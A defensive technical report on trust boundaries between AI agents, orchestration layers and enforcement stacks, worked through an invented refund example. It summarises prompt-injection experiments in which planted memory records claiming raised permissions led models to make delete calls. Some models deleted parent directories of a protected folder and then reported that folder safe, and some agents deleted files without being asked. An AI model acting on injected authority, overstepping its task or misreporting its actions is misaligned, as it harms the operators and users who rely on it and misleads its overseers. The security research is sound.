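# Trust boundaries between external request sources and the enforcement stack in AI deployments

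## The parts of the system and the words used for them

An AI deployment is one or more running AI models together with the tools and data they can reach. Companies use them to answer customers, change records and move money. Much of that work starts with a request from software that the deployment's operator neither wrote nor runs. That software may be a client program on a laptop, an orchestration layer (software that splits a task into steps and sends them to models, agents and tools) or an agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals.

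The trust boundary is the line beyond which the operator must check data and requests rather than take the sender's word for them. External request sources are the clients, agents and orchestration layers that send requests from beyond that line. The enforcement stack is the set of components on the operator's side that authenticate a request, decide how to handle it, carry out the decision and record it.

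This report uses one refund as its example throughout, with invented companies, people and figures. Alice works in customer support at a retailer, which lets her refund up to $500. The retailer has also registered a refund agent for refunds of up to $200. A customer's ticket concerns a $120 order, which Alice wants to refund. Another company owns the orchestration layer that forwards her request.

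### From the ticket to the payment

Alice starts her day by signing in at the retailer's identity provider, the service that checks her password or security key and then issues a token. A token is a data object that carries claims or authority, usually with a signature and an expiry time. A claim is a statement, true or false, about a caller or a request, such as "the caller is Alice" or "this refund belongs to that ticket". The recipient can use a valid signature to confirm which party issued a claim and that nobody has altered it since. A signed claim can still be false, because the identity provider will sign the wrong job title for Alice if that is what it has on file.

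She presses the refund button in her help-desk program, which is the client. The client sends the request to the orchestration layer, which looks up the order and hands the refund step to the agent. The agent reads the ticket and composes a call to the refund tool, specifying the amount ($120), the order and the customer. Chains of this length are ordinary. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common protocol through which agents find and call outside tools. Tabata (2026) writes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical MCP deployment involves a user, a host application and one or more clients, with authorization relationships that may cross organizational boundaries.

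The agent's call then reaches the gateway, the retailer's entry point for such requests. The trust boundary is directly in front of the gateway. The client, the orchestration layer and the agent are all outside it. The agent is outside because text in a ticket can steer it.

The gateway first authenticates the caller (establishes who is asking) by checking the token's signature and expiry time. It then acts as the policy enforcement point, the component in the request's path that carries out the decision to allow or deny it. A separate component, the policy decision point, holds the retailer's rules and makes that decision. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardized the messages between the two, so neither depends on how the other works internally. In the refund case, the query amounts to asking whether Alice may, through this agent, refund $120 on this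 order.

If the answer is yes, the gateway releases the call to the tool, here a small program that instructs the payment system. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this path for a single agent action. A monitor sends the policy engine the facts about the action, the event that triggered it and the authenticated identity of the principal (the person, agent or program to which the system assigns authority and attributes actions). A denied action never reaches the tool, and the caller gets back a denial trace or a feedback message. The monitor can also insert a credential into an outgoing web request on the server side, so the agent does not need to hold the payment system's key.

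The last component is the audit store. It must record both the decision and the effect, because a payment can fail after the gateway has allowed it. It must also name both the person and the agent, because a log that showed only "Alice refunded $120" would omit the program that composed the call. Booth and colleagues list linking an agent's actions to its own non-human identity as one of their aims.

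Most requests through a healthy stack will be unremarkable, but they should be recorded along with the refusals. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation, in which the system observes an action and evaluates it against policy, from enforcement, in which the system blocks, changes or reverses the action. An allowed refund is mediation without enforcement. A system that observes actions only at the points where it might block them lacks the history that later decisions need. Without a record of the previous nine, for example, it would treat the tenth $120 refund in one afternoon as harmless. This argument is based on design, not measurement, but it is hard to see how a daily limit could work without such a record.

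### What a verified name leaves open

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that caller may do. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's main document on zero trust, treats them as separate functions that both come before access. It also says that authentication and authorization for one resource should not automatically give access to another.

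In the refund example, suppose that the token is genuine and the caller is Alice. The gateway still doesn't have her refund limit, the agent's limit, or any evidence that this order deserves a refund. If Alice asked for $900 instead of $120, her token would still verify, even though the request should be refused.

Attaching a permission to the verified name helps, but it leaves a gap that programmers found decades ago. *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy's 1988 paper, describes it through what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The billing file was in the same directory. A user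 learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write there, and the company lost its billing information.

The operating system correctly identified the calling program, and nobody forged an identity. Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and could not specify which to use for a given write. In his sense, a confused deputy is a component that someone induces to use its own legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

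Tymshare could not fix the problem by having the compiler refuse names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. A list of forbidden files would have needed an update with every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify a file and authorize the holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold its own capability for the statistics file. A user without a capability for the billing file would have none to give the compiler.

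The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler. It is registered to issue refunds of up to $200, but it works for people who have their own limits or no refund rights at all. Suppose a warehouse employee with no refund rights sends the agent a request for $120 through the same orchestration layer. If the policy decision point receives only "refund agent, $120", it will compare $120 with $200 and allow the payment, so the employee will have used the agent's authority to make a refund they had no right to make. Designers of current protocols have also run into this problem. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) presents the July 2026 revision of MCP as turning lessons from confused-deputy failures, and from confusion over which service a token was meant for, into fixed requirements.

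### The reference monitor

The decision has to rest on the right facts, and it also has to be impossible to avoid. The standard reference for the second requirement is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and its advisers worried about a user with legitimate access who could write programs. The report proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with callers down the side, resources along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the retailer's grid, the cell for the refund agent and the refund tool would read "up to $200".

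Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism.

1. It must always be invoked. If the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards as the mechanism itself.
2. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter proves nothing.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

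His example of failure was a Honeywell machine of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system switched that confinement off when it did work on users' behalf, which broke the first requirement. If the operating system is itself counted as the monitor, it broke the third requirement, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

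The modern term "trusted computing base" means the set of components whose failure or compromise would break the security guarantee. For the refund, it includes at least the gateway, the identity provider, the policy decision point with its rules, and the operating systems underneath them. The agent stays outside it only as long as the refund tool accepts calls from the gateway alone. If the agent had a copy of the payment key, it could pay anyone, and the retailer's guarantee would depend on the language model not misusing the key.

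Writing the rule into the agent's instructions ("never refund more than $200") has the same problem. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which analyses agents as if they were operating systems, argues that such a rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is supposed to control, so the text can override it no matter how carefully the rule is worded or the model is trained. A monitor therefore has to sit outside the model. The paper adds that this is not sufficient, because the check must cover every path, and a second model acting as the monitor would still be reading text that the agent controls.

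Whether a monitor covers every path depends mostly on where it is placed and who holds the credentials. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) puts a broker between agents and cloud infrastructure APIs, and makes every path that can change something reject any credential except the broker's. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor at the host's input and output layer, where it runs on every event in both directions. This design depends on the isolation around the agent leaving no other channel open. A monitor at the layer that dispatches tool calls detects only the actions an agent declares, so it will miss a network connection that the refund agent opens from a script.

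The usual objection to checking everything is that it takes time. In *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate Anderson's requirements for company systems and stress that every access needs a check, not only the first. They cite another project's measurement of 0.021 milliseconds per request, which they treat as a lower bound because it leaves out much of the work that their own design would need. Even so, delay looks like the smaller problem. The retailer is probably least likely to meet the third requirement, because an identity provider, a gateway and a policy engine, each on its own operating system, add up to far more code than anyone can analyse completely.

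### What network location is worth

Anderson stated the assumptions behind the reference monitor openly: positive identification of all users at all times, physical security, and protected communication between users and the system. He was particularly worried about networks. He wrote that computers accepted one another's messages as valid on the questionable assumption that the other machine was reliable, and that a malicious user in control of one machine might compromise the whole network.

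Companies nevertheless spent the following decades building on a version of that assumption. A firewall kept strangers out, but anyone inside could reach a broad range of systems, so an attacker who got past the firewall could move from one to the next. Zero trust is the reaction to this. Its central principle, in the words of Rose and colleagues, is that "Network location alone does not imply trust." The operator assumes that an attacker is already on its network and holds requests from inside to the same security requirements as requests from outside. Location may still be one input to a decision, along with the time of day or the state of the device.

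Rose and colleagues explain the remaining difficulty using an airport boarding area, an example of what they call an implicit trust zone. Everyone there has passed through a security checkpoint and is trusted to the level of that checkpoint. The checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it, so the zone should be as small as possible and the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects. For the retailer, this means putting a check directly in front of the refund tool and applying it to the orchestration company's requests even when they arrive over a private network link.

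An operator who opens a deployment to unknown agents can apply the principle in this guidance but will find no worked-out procedure for doing so. Rose and colleagues apply their principles to work within an organization or with partner organizations, which covers Alice and the orchestration company. They exclude anonymous public processes because an organization cannot impose its internal policies on the general public. Booth and colleagues, who write specifically about agents, leave external agents from untrusted sources out of their first effort.

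### Four questions about one refund

Before paying a refund, the retailer needs to know who is asking, what they may do, and what the refund is for. The requester could be Alice, the agent that composed the call, or the company whose software carried it. A $120 refund is within both Alice's $500 limit and the agent's $200 limit, but a $300 refund would be within Alice's limit and over the agent's. The retailer must also check the purpose, because Alice could send $120 to a friend's account without exceeding any limit. Only the connection to the ticket and its order distinguishes the legitimate refund from that payment.

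A fourth question is what the parts of the stack assume about one another. The policy decision point relies on the gateway to have verified the token. The gateway relies on the reply having come from the real policy decision point, and the refund tool relies on nobody else being able to reach it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which specifies what must hold before a high-risk AI action may go ahead, explicitly leaves such matters outside its rules. It treats complete mediation, protection of the component that verifies, exclusive control of the means to act and the absence of other paths as assumptions about the deployment.

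The safety of those assumptions depends partly on whether the components share a process, a host or an administrator, and partly on which teams are responsible for them. Liu and colleagues propose that AI platform and governance teams own the rules for admitting a request, that cloud, security and operations teams own the environment that executes it, and that a data authority under the chief information officer govern access to the records. At the retailer, the team that writes the $200 rule may never have seen the network settings that determine whether the agent can reach the payment system without going through the gateway.

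## Deciding which components count as untrusted

Alice's help-desk program, the orchestration layer and the refund agent are all outside the trust boundary, even if the retailer thinks well of the companies behind them. Whether a component counts as untrusted depends on who controls it and what it reads. Each of these three is untrusted for a different reason and needs a different check.

### Clients, agents and orchestration layers

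The client runs on a machine that someone else controls. That person can alter the program or write a request by hand, so any field in the request can hold any value. Suppose the help-desk program disables the refund button for amounts above $500. This protects Alice from a mistake, but anyone who can send a request without the program can still request a larger refund. The gateway therefore has to repeat every check that the client makes.

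Authenticating an agent doesn't show the retailer whose wishes the agent's calls reflect. Even if the retailer has verified the agent's credential, knows its developer and is sure that nobody has changed its code, the agent still reads the customer's ticket in the same input as its instructions. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, adds that markers in that input show where each part came from but don't confirm a claim of authority made inside a part.

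Agents also overstep when nobody is attacking them. In one of Leong's tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received 150 ordinary requests to list or archive files. In three of those trials, the model also tried to delete something without being asked. That is a low rate from one artificial setting, but it shows that a well-known developer's name doesn't guarantee that an agent will do only what it was asked.

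The orchestration layer often holds broad authority of its own so that it can forward other parties' requests. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) studies AI systems shared by several tenants, which are customers or departments whose data the operator must keep separate. It describes agents that call tools with their own credentials instead of the end user's authorization, and so may reach data that the user could not. Hardy's compiler had the same problem on a smaller scale. The retailer sees one authenticated company, but that company's requests come from Alice, the warehouse employee and perhaps the staff of other retailers. Orchestration software also carries material from one step to the next. If nothing rechecks permissions at each turn, a document that entered a conversation legitimately can reach someone who should not see it.

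A developer can write a limit into the orchestration layer, but that limit won't bind a caller who reaches the refund tool by another path. In *Faramesh*, a design for an authorization layer between agents and tools, Fatmi (2026) goes too far in arguing that refusal at the moment of execution is structurally impossible in the orchestration layer. Fatmi's reason is that orchestration frameworks arrange plans and are designed on the assumption that the resulting actions may run.

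### Sorting the fields of a request

Labeling a whole component untrusted is too coarse for designing a system, so it is more practical to decide trust for each field. For example, the retailer can't pay a refund without reading some fields in the orchestration layer's request, such as the order number.

The builder starts by capturing a real request at the gateway, including its headers, the tool's arguments and any metadata that the client or the orchestration layer added. Every field goes on a list and gets one of three marks:

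- **Derived by the stack.** The stack computes the value or looks it up, and ignores whatever the sender put there.
- **Verified by the stack.** The sender supplies the value, and the stack checks it against a signature or a record that the sender cannot write.
- **Data only.** The stack may store the value, display it or pass it to a model, but no rule may treat it as a reason to allow anything.

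It makes sense to try the marks in that order because the sender can't forge a derived value. If nobody can say how to check a field, it is data only, or the gateway strips it out. If a check can't finish, perhaps because the order database is down, the stack should refuse the request (fail closed).

For Alice's $120 refund the list might look like this.

| Field | Mark | What the stack does with it |
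|---|---|---|
| Time of the request | Derived | Uses its own clock |
| Token naming Alice | Verified | Checks the signature, the expiry time and the service it was meant for |
| Agent's credential | Verified | Matches it to the registered refund agent |
| "User: Alice" and "role: supervisor" in the request body | Data only | Takes her name from the token and her $500 limit from the retailer's records |
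| Order number | Verified | Finds the order in the retailer's database |
| Amount | Verified | Compares it with what the customer paid, less earlier refunds, and with both refund limits |
| Account to pay | Derived | Takes it from the original payment |
| Ticket number | Verified | Confirms that the ticket concerns this order |
| "Approved: yes" | Data only | Looks for an approval in its own records |
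| Reason for the refund, text of the ticket | Data only | Keeps it for the audit store |
| Conversation history and earlier tool results | Data only | Fetches again anything that the decision needs |

Some of these marks are easy to get wrong. The sender can influence which account gets paid, even though the stack takes the account from the order, because the sender chose the order number. An attacker who can't specify a bank account can still give the number of an accomplice's order. A derived value is only as trustworthy as the key used to look it up, which is why the ticket number has to match the order. For the order number, "verified" means only that the order exists and that the ticket refers to it, not that Alice intended this particular order.

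The published designs contain working versions of all this. In Arceo and Narsing's system, the software tags each document with its owner when the document arrives and later builds the database query from the current user's attributes, so the user cannot choose which tenant's documents to search. Fatmi's parser discards the agent's natural-language justification before the policy decision point sees the action, so a persuasive justification cannot influence the decision. The retailer will want to keep the justification in its audit store, but the rules should never take it as input.

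Retrieved documents, stored memories and tool results bring outside text across the boundary to the model, as requests do, and a builder who lists only the fields of the request will miss them. Leong found this gap in a defence that checked a signature on every memory record but not on tool results, so it had no effect on an attacker's instruction that arrived as a fake tool result.

### Why the model cannot do the sorting

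A simpler plan would be to tell the model which sources to believe and let it do the sorting. Leong, an independent researcher, tested how models handle this. All figures here come from the heavily revised version of the paper, dated 20 October 2026.

The setting is a file-management assistant with a tool that deletes files. Its memory holds a legitimate instruction to preserve certain files, and a second record in which the attacker claims some authority and calls for a deletion. The attacker can write memory records or influence tool results, but can't change the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the software around the model, and has no cryptographic keys. A trial counts as an execution if the model emits a structured call to the delete tool that real software would carry out without asking again. The files are harmless, and most of the experiments only simulate the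 deletion. Leong did not test whether the results carry over to harmful tasks.

When the attack used one fixed wording and the system prompt did not prohibit deletion, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each called the delete tool in all 150 trials. Their baseline rates were 0%, 36% and 62%, respectively. Anthropic's models never called it in more than 2,400 trials of the standard attack, but a differently constructed attack later worked on Claude-Sonnet-4-6 in 69.3% of trials.

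Results from one wording are weak evidence about others, so Leong also ran 50 wordings on 29 endpoints, which gave 14,294 valid trials. (An endpoint here is a model name on an institutional gateway. Leong could not confirm which build of the model answered.) The result depends heavily on how trials are scored. The memory record protected one directory, but none of the 50 wordings named a directory, and many models chose to delete the parent directory that contained it. On a real file system, that would normally delete the protected files too. Leong's scoring rule, fixed before data collection, counted those trials as abstentions.

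| What counts as an execution | Mean over endpoints (95% interval) | Endpoints above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A delete call that names the protected directory (rule fixed in advance) | 1.21% (0.5–2.1%) | 4 of 29 |
| A delete call on the protected directory, anything inside it or a parent (rule chosen after seeing the data) | 12.9% (6.6–20.1%) | 13 of 29 |
| Any delete call, wherever it points | 20.2% (11.4–29.9%) | 16 of 29 |

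Every row covers the same trials. The middle rule fits the security question best, because an operator cares whether the protected files survive. However, Leong chose it after seeing the results, and the simulated tool reported success for any directory without deleting anything, so nobody observed the damage. The first rule on its own is still badly misleading, since GPT-4.1-mini scores 0% under it and 41.4% under the middle rule. Without a planted record, the rates were all below 1%, so the planted record does account for the higher rates.

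Two other models read what the assistants had written in 1,647 of the trials where the delete call named a parent directory. In 62.1% of these trials, both models judged that the assistant had reported a deletion while also stating or implying that the protected directory was safe. In the audit store, an agent's account of its own actions is therefore data only, like the reason given for a refund.

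Stricter instructions help up to a point. With new wordings and a system prompt that prohibited deletion, 15 models executed deletions in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76%), and GPT-4.1-mini alone accounted for 120 of the 132. Leong warns against treating this as a repeat of the earlier test, since the policy, wordings and message construction all changed. In a smaller experiment, closer to the refund case, a user asked three models with read-only instructions to delete something. When the memory contained a record claiming that the assistant's permissions had been temporarily raised, the models made a delete call in 53 of 150 trials. GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of those calls, one in every trial it was given. When the record gave only an operational reason for the deletion, no model made the call. An unverified claim about permissions was therefore enough to cancel the operator's restriction in GPT-4.1-mini,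 and the "role: supervisor" field in Alice's request is also such a claim.

Asking the model to inspect its context first gives mixed results. In a test on ten endpoints, models given this instruction still deleted in 509 of 3,000 trials. Only 25 of those 509 responses expressed doubt about the planted record, so models that voiced suspicion mostly did not delete. But the effect depended on how the operator phrased the instruction. GPT-4.1-mini deleted in 6 of 150 trials under one version and in all 150 under another. Attack wording mattered as much. GPT-5.5 ignored the attack when it carried conspicuous authority markers, but carried it out in 80.7% to 100% of trials when Leong reworded it calmly. Claude-Sonnet-5 withstood 900 queries from an adaptive automated attacker. Some models are much better at this than others, but an operator cannot know whether a model that resists one wording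 will resist the next.

A measured execution rate may not last. Leong recorded GPT-5.4 executing in 100% of trials in July 2026 and in none on 19 August. GPT-5.2 went from 0% in July to 24.2% on 14 August and 9.3% two days later. These comparisons mix different scripts or wordings, so they can't isolate the effect of time, and Leong doesn't claim to know whether the provider changed anything. The cleanest evidence comes from a single experiment in which two backend deployments answered under the name GPT-4.1. In the same condition, one executed in 16 of 74 trials and the other in 1 of 126. A measured rate describes a deployment on the days of the test, so an operator who relies on it has to measure again after every change, including unannounced ones.

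### What checks outside the model caught

Leong then moved the checks out of the model and ran 1,350 trials in a sandbox with GPT-5.1, Claude-Sonnet-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. This time the deletions were real, on a test directory tree, and comparing the files before and after each trial showed what had changed.

The first check ran before the model received any input. Every legitimate record carried a tag that only someone with the secret key could compute. In 750 trials, the incoming record had no tag, had a tag made with the wrong key, had changed since signing, was too old, or had already been used once. The check rejected all 750 records.

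The second check compared each delete call with a token that allowed deletions in one directory only. The models made 83 attempts to delete something outside that directory, and none succeeded. In 34 of those attempts, the path included a symbolic link (a file-system shortcut) inside the permitted directory that pointed outside it. The check followed the link before deciding. The simpler check Leong had used earlier, which only compared the text of paths, would have allowed all 34.

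Leong openly explains why these numbers look better than they are. The checks are deterministic, so a record with the wrong tag fails by construction, and a score of 750 out of 750 shows only that the code does what its author intended. It doesn't estimate how the system would hold up against someone who studies it, steals a key or finds a tool that the gate doesn't cover. Gemini-2.5-Pro three times called a code-execution tool that was not on the gate's list. The sandbox ran nothing in response, but another deployment might have. Only 33 of a separate set of 473 attack cases exercised the checks, and they exposed a flaw in the monitor, which accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future.

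The most important result for anyone building a boundary is that an attacker's request can pass both the signature check and the token check. In 42 trials, a legitimate source had signed a record containing an attacker's request to delete something inside a permitted directory, and the runtime held a valid token for that directory. The deletion went ahead in 31 trials (74%). Both checks worked as designed, since the signature was genuine and the deletion was in scope, but no legitimate party had wanted the deletion.

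The same thing can happen with the refund. A customer writes a ticket and uses it to persuade the agent to refund $120 on a real order that doesn't qualify for a refund. The token is valid, the agent is registered, the ticket matches the order and the amount is under both limits, so every field in the table passes. Sorting the fields prevents an attacker from inventing authority, but the attacker can still influence how the agent uses the authority it already has.

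### How far to rely on Leong's figures

The revised paper withdraws much of the first version. Leong had written that vendors were notified of the findings before publication and that the code, data and prompts were available under an open licence. In fact, Leong notified no vendor and had not made those materials available, and they do not accompany the new version either.

The best-known result of the first version has also been dropped. That version reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected the fabricated authority in 98.7% of trials and deleted anyway in 99.3%. The 98.7% figure came from a keyword search that mostly matched denials, such as a statement that there was no sign of fabrication. When Leong repeated the experiment and had two models judge the full responses, one found a single response in 150 that treated the claim as fabricated, and the other found none. GPT-4.1-mini had complied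 because it accepted the claim as genuine.

The other corrections are these:

- The 1.21% rate no longer stands alone as the headline.
- No result file supports a run in which an attacker broke a combined defence 60% of the time.
- Outputs that Leong had read as a model complying after losing its tendency to refuse were mostly still refusals in different words.
- Nobody can reproduce the stated total of more than 256,000 trials, and Leong found no record behind the agreement figures for the human coding.
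- The low rate under the strict system prompt is not a lower bound, and it does depend on which model wrote the attack wordings.

The author checked the remaining numbers with scripts and some model-based auditing agents, but no other person has replicated them, so the rates are best treated as one researcher's careful but unconfirmed report. The case for checking outside the model rests on the shared input, so it would hold even if every percentage above were wrong.

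### Where the orchestration loop runs

A gate protects only the calls that pass through it, so it matters which side of the boundary runs the loop in which a model proposes a tool call, receives the result and proposes the next one. With client-side orchestration, the caller's software runs the loop and contacts the server for model output, searches and tools. With server-side orchestration, the operator runs the loop and the caller only sends the question.

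Arceo and Narsing compared client-side and server-side loops on a test system with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) and 300 documents. They ran each arrangement with and without a gate, which checked the user's attributes before a search and filtered the results afterwards. They then sent 300 queries in which a user from one tenant looked for another's documents. Without the gate, between 98% and 100% of these queries returned something they shouldn't have, wherever the loop ran, while none did with the gate. They also tried 90 prompt injections per arrangement, which caused leaks in 80% of cases with the ungated client-side loop, 62% with the ungated server-side loop and none with either gated loop.

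In these numbers, the gate accounts for all of the reduction in leakage, and the location of the loop makes no difference. Arceo and Narsing acknowledge this but respond that the client-side result depends on an honest client. A compromised client can skip the gated search and call an ungated one, which brings leakage back to nearly total. They argue this from the design and did not test a misbehaving client. The argument is good, but it assumes that an ungated search endpoint is available. An operator can remove the easiest attack by closing that endpoint, without moving the loop.

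That option matters to the retailer, which can't move another company's orchestration layer onto its own servers but can make the refund tool refuse every call that doesn't come from its gateway. The retailer still can't control what the orchestration company stores between steps or whether it mixes different users' conversations. Those are the better reasons to run the loop server-side when that is possible.

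In the tests, server-side orchestration added about three seconds per query, and at high load the client-side loop handled roughly twice as many queries. Arceo and Narsing therefore concede that client-side orchestration is a pragmatic choice where all tenants are trusted. They expect hybrids that keep authorization, stored state and audit on the server and the rest on the client. The concession is reasonable for a company whose departments may read one another's files anyway, but it covers only the people who send requests. The text that comes with those requests may still be untrusted, since a ticket that Alice opens can contain an attack even if Alice herself is wholly trustworthy.

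Running the loop on the server also doesn't make everything in it trustworthy. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak whatever enters its context, so their gate has to act before the context exists. The server can't control tools that run on the client. Their design doesn't protect against a compromised server process or a malicious administrator, and it relies on the authentication service to match each token to the right tenant.

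### Two lists of trusted parts

Fatmi and Liu and colleagues both write down what their designs trust, which makes it possible to compare them.

Fatmi's trusted computing base contains only three components: the one that puts each proposed action into a standard form, the engine that decides on it and the append-only log of decisions. Agent frameworks, language models, the tools themselves and privileged human operators are outside it. The attacker in this threat model tries to call tools directly, disguise an action by rephrasing it, flood the system with requests or forge the record of where a decision came from.

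Liu and colleagues trust more components, including the software that admits and governs each run, the registry of approved skills (packaged, versioned behaviours that an agent can use), the policy evaluator, the gates and a service that verifies the machines on which the work runs. Model output is untrusted and counts only as a request for authority. Outside content is also untrusted, and the system decides which actions a run may take before fetching any of it. Skills are semi-trusted because their authors are known and accountable, but a skill may behave differently from its description.

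The two lists treat models the same way but differ on tools, and Fatmi's list is too short. It leaves tools outside the trusted computing base but assumes that they obey the decisions they receive. If the refund tool pays out without waiting for a decision, the guarantee fails, so the tool belongs on the list. Identity systems belong there too. Fatmi treats them as upstream suppliers of information, but if the identity provider gives the wrong name, the engine will reach a correct decision about the wrong person. The retailer's trusted computing base already includes the identity provider, and it should also include the part of the refund tool that checks for a decision.

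"Semi-trusted" fairly describes the refund agent, because it has a registered developer whom the retailer can hold to account. But the category is too vague for a programmer to implement, since a gateway can't partly accept a field. The gateway should verify the agent's registration and still treat its explanation of why the customer deserves a refund only as data.

Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who can combine approved skills into a harmful sequence, which any list of components will miss. For example, a skill that reads customer records and another that publishes documents may each be safe alone, but running the first and then the second may be harmful. Their design therefore applies its rules to the whole path of a run.

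Neither design has been tested much. Fatmi ran a prototype on one workstation and reports that none of 10,000 direct tool calls got past it. The same tests give a coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by Fatmi's definition means that about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid decision. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can bypass the boundary. Liu and colleagues checked a small reference model of their data rules against its specification in 1,024 artificial combinations of faults, and it matched every time. They have not tested their central hypothesis, that a company can add capabilities and computing capacity independently of each other at an acceptable cost. Both lists are useful arguments about what to trust, but they are not yet evidence that the resulting system is safe.

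### When the orchestrator is the company's own code

If the retailer ends its contract and writes its own orchestration layer, its engineers will know every line, and the software will run on its own servers. Treating the layer as untrusted would then look like paying for checks on the retailer's own work.

The retailer may put its own orchestrator inside the trust boundary, and Arceo and Narsing recommend much the same. But the orchestrator then joins the trusted computing base and has to meet Anderson's requirements. Orchestration software is poorly suited to complete analysis because it contains the business workflows, which Liu and colleagues say typically change at intervals of hours to weeks. The retailer would have to re-examine its trusted computing base every time someone changed the returns process.

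Writing the orchestrator in-house removes the worry about a client on somebody else's machine, but not the risk from the model, which still reads the customer's ticket and proposes the next call. Even a bug-free orchestrator will pass on the model's bad proposals.

Checking adds less delay than the objection suggests. The gate in Arceo and Narsing's tests added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took three to seven seconds to answer through a commercial API. Fatmi's prototype took 2.24 milliseconds for a typical decision and less than 10 for 95% of decisions. These are small test systems, and a busy company's figures would differ, but the delays would have to be far longer before anyone waiting for a language model noticed. The three seconds in the server-side tests came from moving the loop, and an operator can check every refund without moving it.

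Distrusting requests based only on their source can block legitimate work along with attacks. In one of Leong's experiments, a filter that judged requests by their source label cut successful attacks from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate privileged request that came from a user or a tool. An operator who saw that would rightly switch the filter off. Deciding trust separately for each field avoids this problem, because Alice's refund can go through based on what the stack has verified, regardless of whose software delivered the request.

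An in-house orchestrator makes the sorting easier. The retailer can have it pass on each user's own token instead of one shared credential, and send fewer fields. The orchestrator should still have to ask the gateway for each refund and should hold no payment key, because a single call to the refund tool pays out money. Other systems may need less. Arceo and Narsing call their architecture unnecessary for public data and single-tenant deployments, and a search tool over published manuals could probably do without most of these checks.

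## Checking who is making the request

The refund agent's call reaches the gateway with a signed token. A valid signature shows that the token was signed with some key and hasn't changed since. The gateway must still check whether that key belongs to the retailer's identity provider, whether the provider issued the token for this gateway, and whether the program presenting the token is the one it was issued to.

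Most such tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a format defined in the internet standard RFC 7519. A JWT has a header that describes the signature, a body that lists the claims, and the signature itself, which covers both. Anyone who holds an ordinary JWT can read it, because the issuer signs the body without encrypting it. A companion document, RFC 8725, collects the mistakes that developers had made with JWTs by 2020 and gives rules to prevent them. Most of the rules below come from these two documents.

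The refund agent's token might contain the following.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| alg | ES256 | Signature algorithm |
| kid | key-7 | Which of the issuer's keys signed it |
| typ | at+jwt | An access token, for calling a service |
| iss | retailer-idp | The issuer, here the retailer's identity provider |
| sub | refund-agent | The principal that the token names |
| aud | refund-gateway | The audience, the one service that should accept it |
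| iat, exp | 10:00, 10:05 | Time of issue and time of expiry |
| jti | 81f3 | An ID that no other token has |
| cnf | fingerprint of a public key | The key that the caller must prove it holds |

### Ten checks in order

1. Permitted algorithm. The header names the algorithm for checking the signature, but the sender controls the header. The gateway therefore needs its own short list of algorithms and must refuse everything else. Without that list, a sender can write "none", the standard's value for unsigned tokens, and some libraries used to accept the result. RFC 8725 also ties each key to a single algorithm, because attackers had tricked libraries into treating a public key as a shared secret.
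2. Trusted issuer and its key. The gateway looks up the issuer in its own configuration and takes the key from there. A JWT header can also contain a key, or a link to one. A gateway that uses it will accept a stranger's signature on the strength of the stranger's own key.
3. Signature. The gateway verifies the signature over the header and the claims. If it doesn't, anyone can change "refund-agent" to "payments-admin". Developers skip this check by accident more easily than one would think, since many JWT libraries have one function that decodes a token and another that verifies it, and both return the claims.
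4. Token type. An identity provider may use the same key to sign access tokens and ID tokens, which tell a client that Alice has signed in. A gateway that ignores the type could accept proof of a login as permission to call the refund tool.
5. Audience. The gateway must find its own name in the token. Otherwise, the shipping service could take a token that the agent had sent it and use it to request refunds. Where one issuer serves several services, RFC 8725 requires each service to refuse a token with no audience.
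6. Validity times. A token from last year's log file should be useless. RFC 7519 makes the expiry time optional, so the gateway has to insist on one. The standard allows some leeway for clocks that disagree, usually no more than a few minutes.
7. Replay. Someone who records a valid request can send it again, and the retailer would pay $120 twice. Many access tokens are reusable until they expire, but this retailer issues one token per refund and refuses an ID that it has already seen. All copies of the gateway need to share the list of used IDs.
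8. Proof of key possession. The caller signs something fresh with the private key that matches the fingerprint in the token. Without this check, a stolen token works for whoever has it.
9. Revocation. If the retailer shuts down the agent at 10:01, the token still has a valid signature and four minutes to run. The gateway can ask the issuer whether the token is still good or consult a list of withdrawn ones. A gateway that does neither has to wait for the token to expire.
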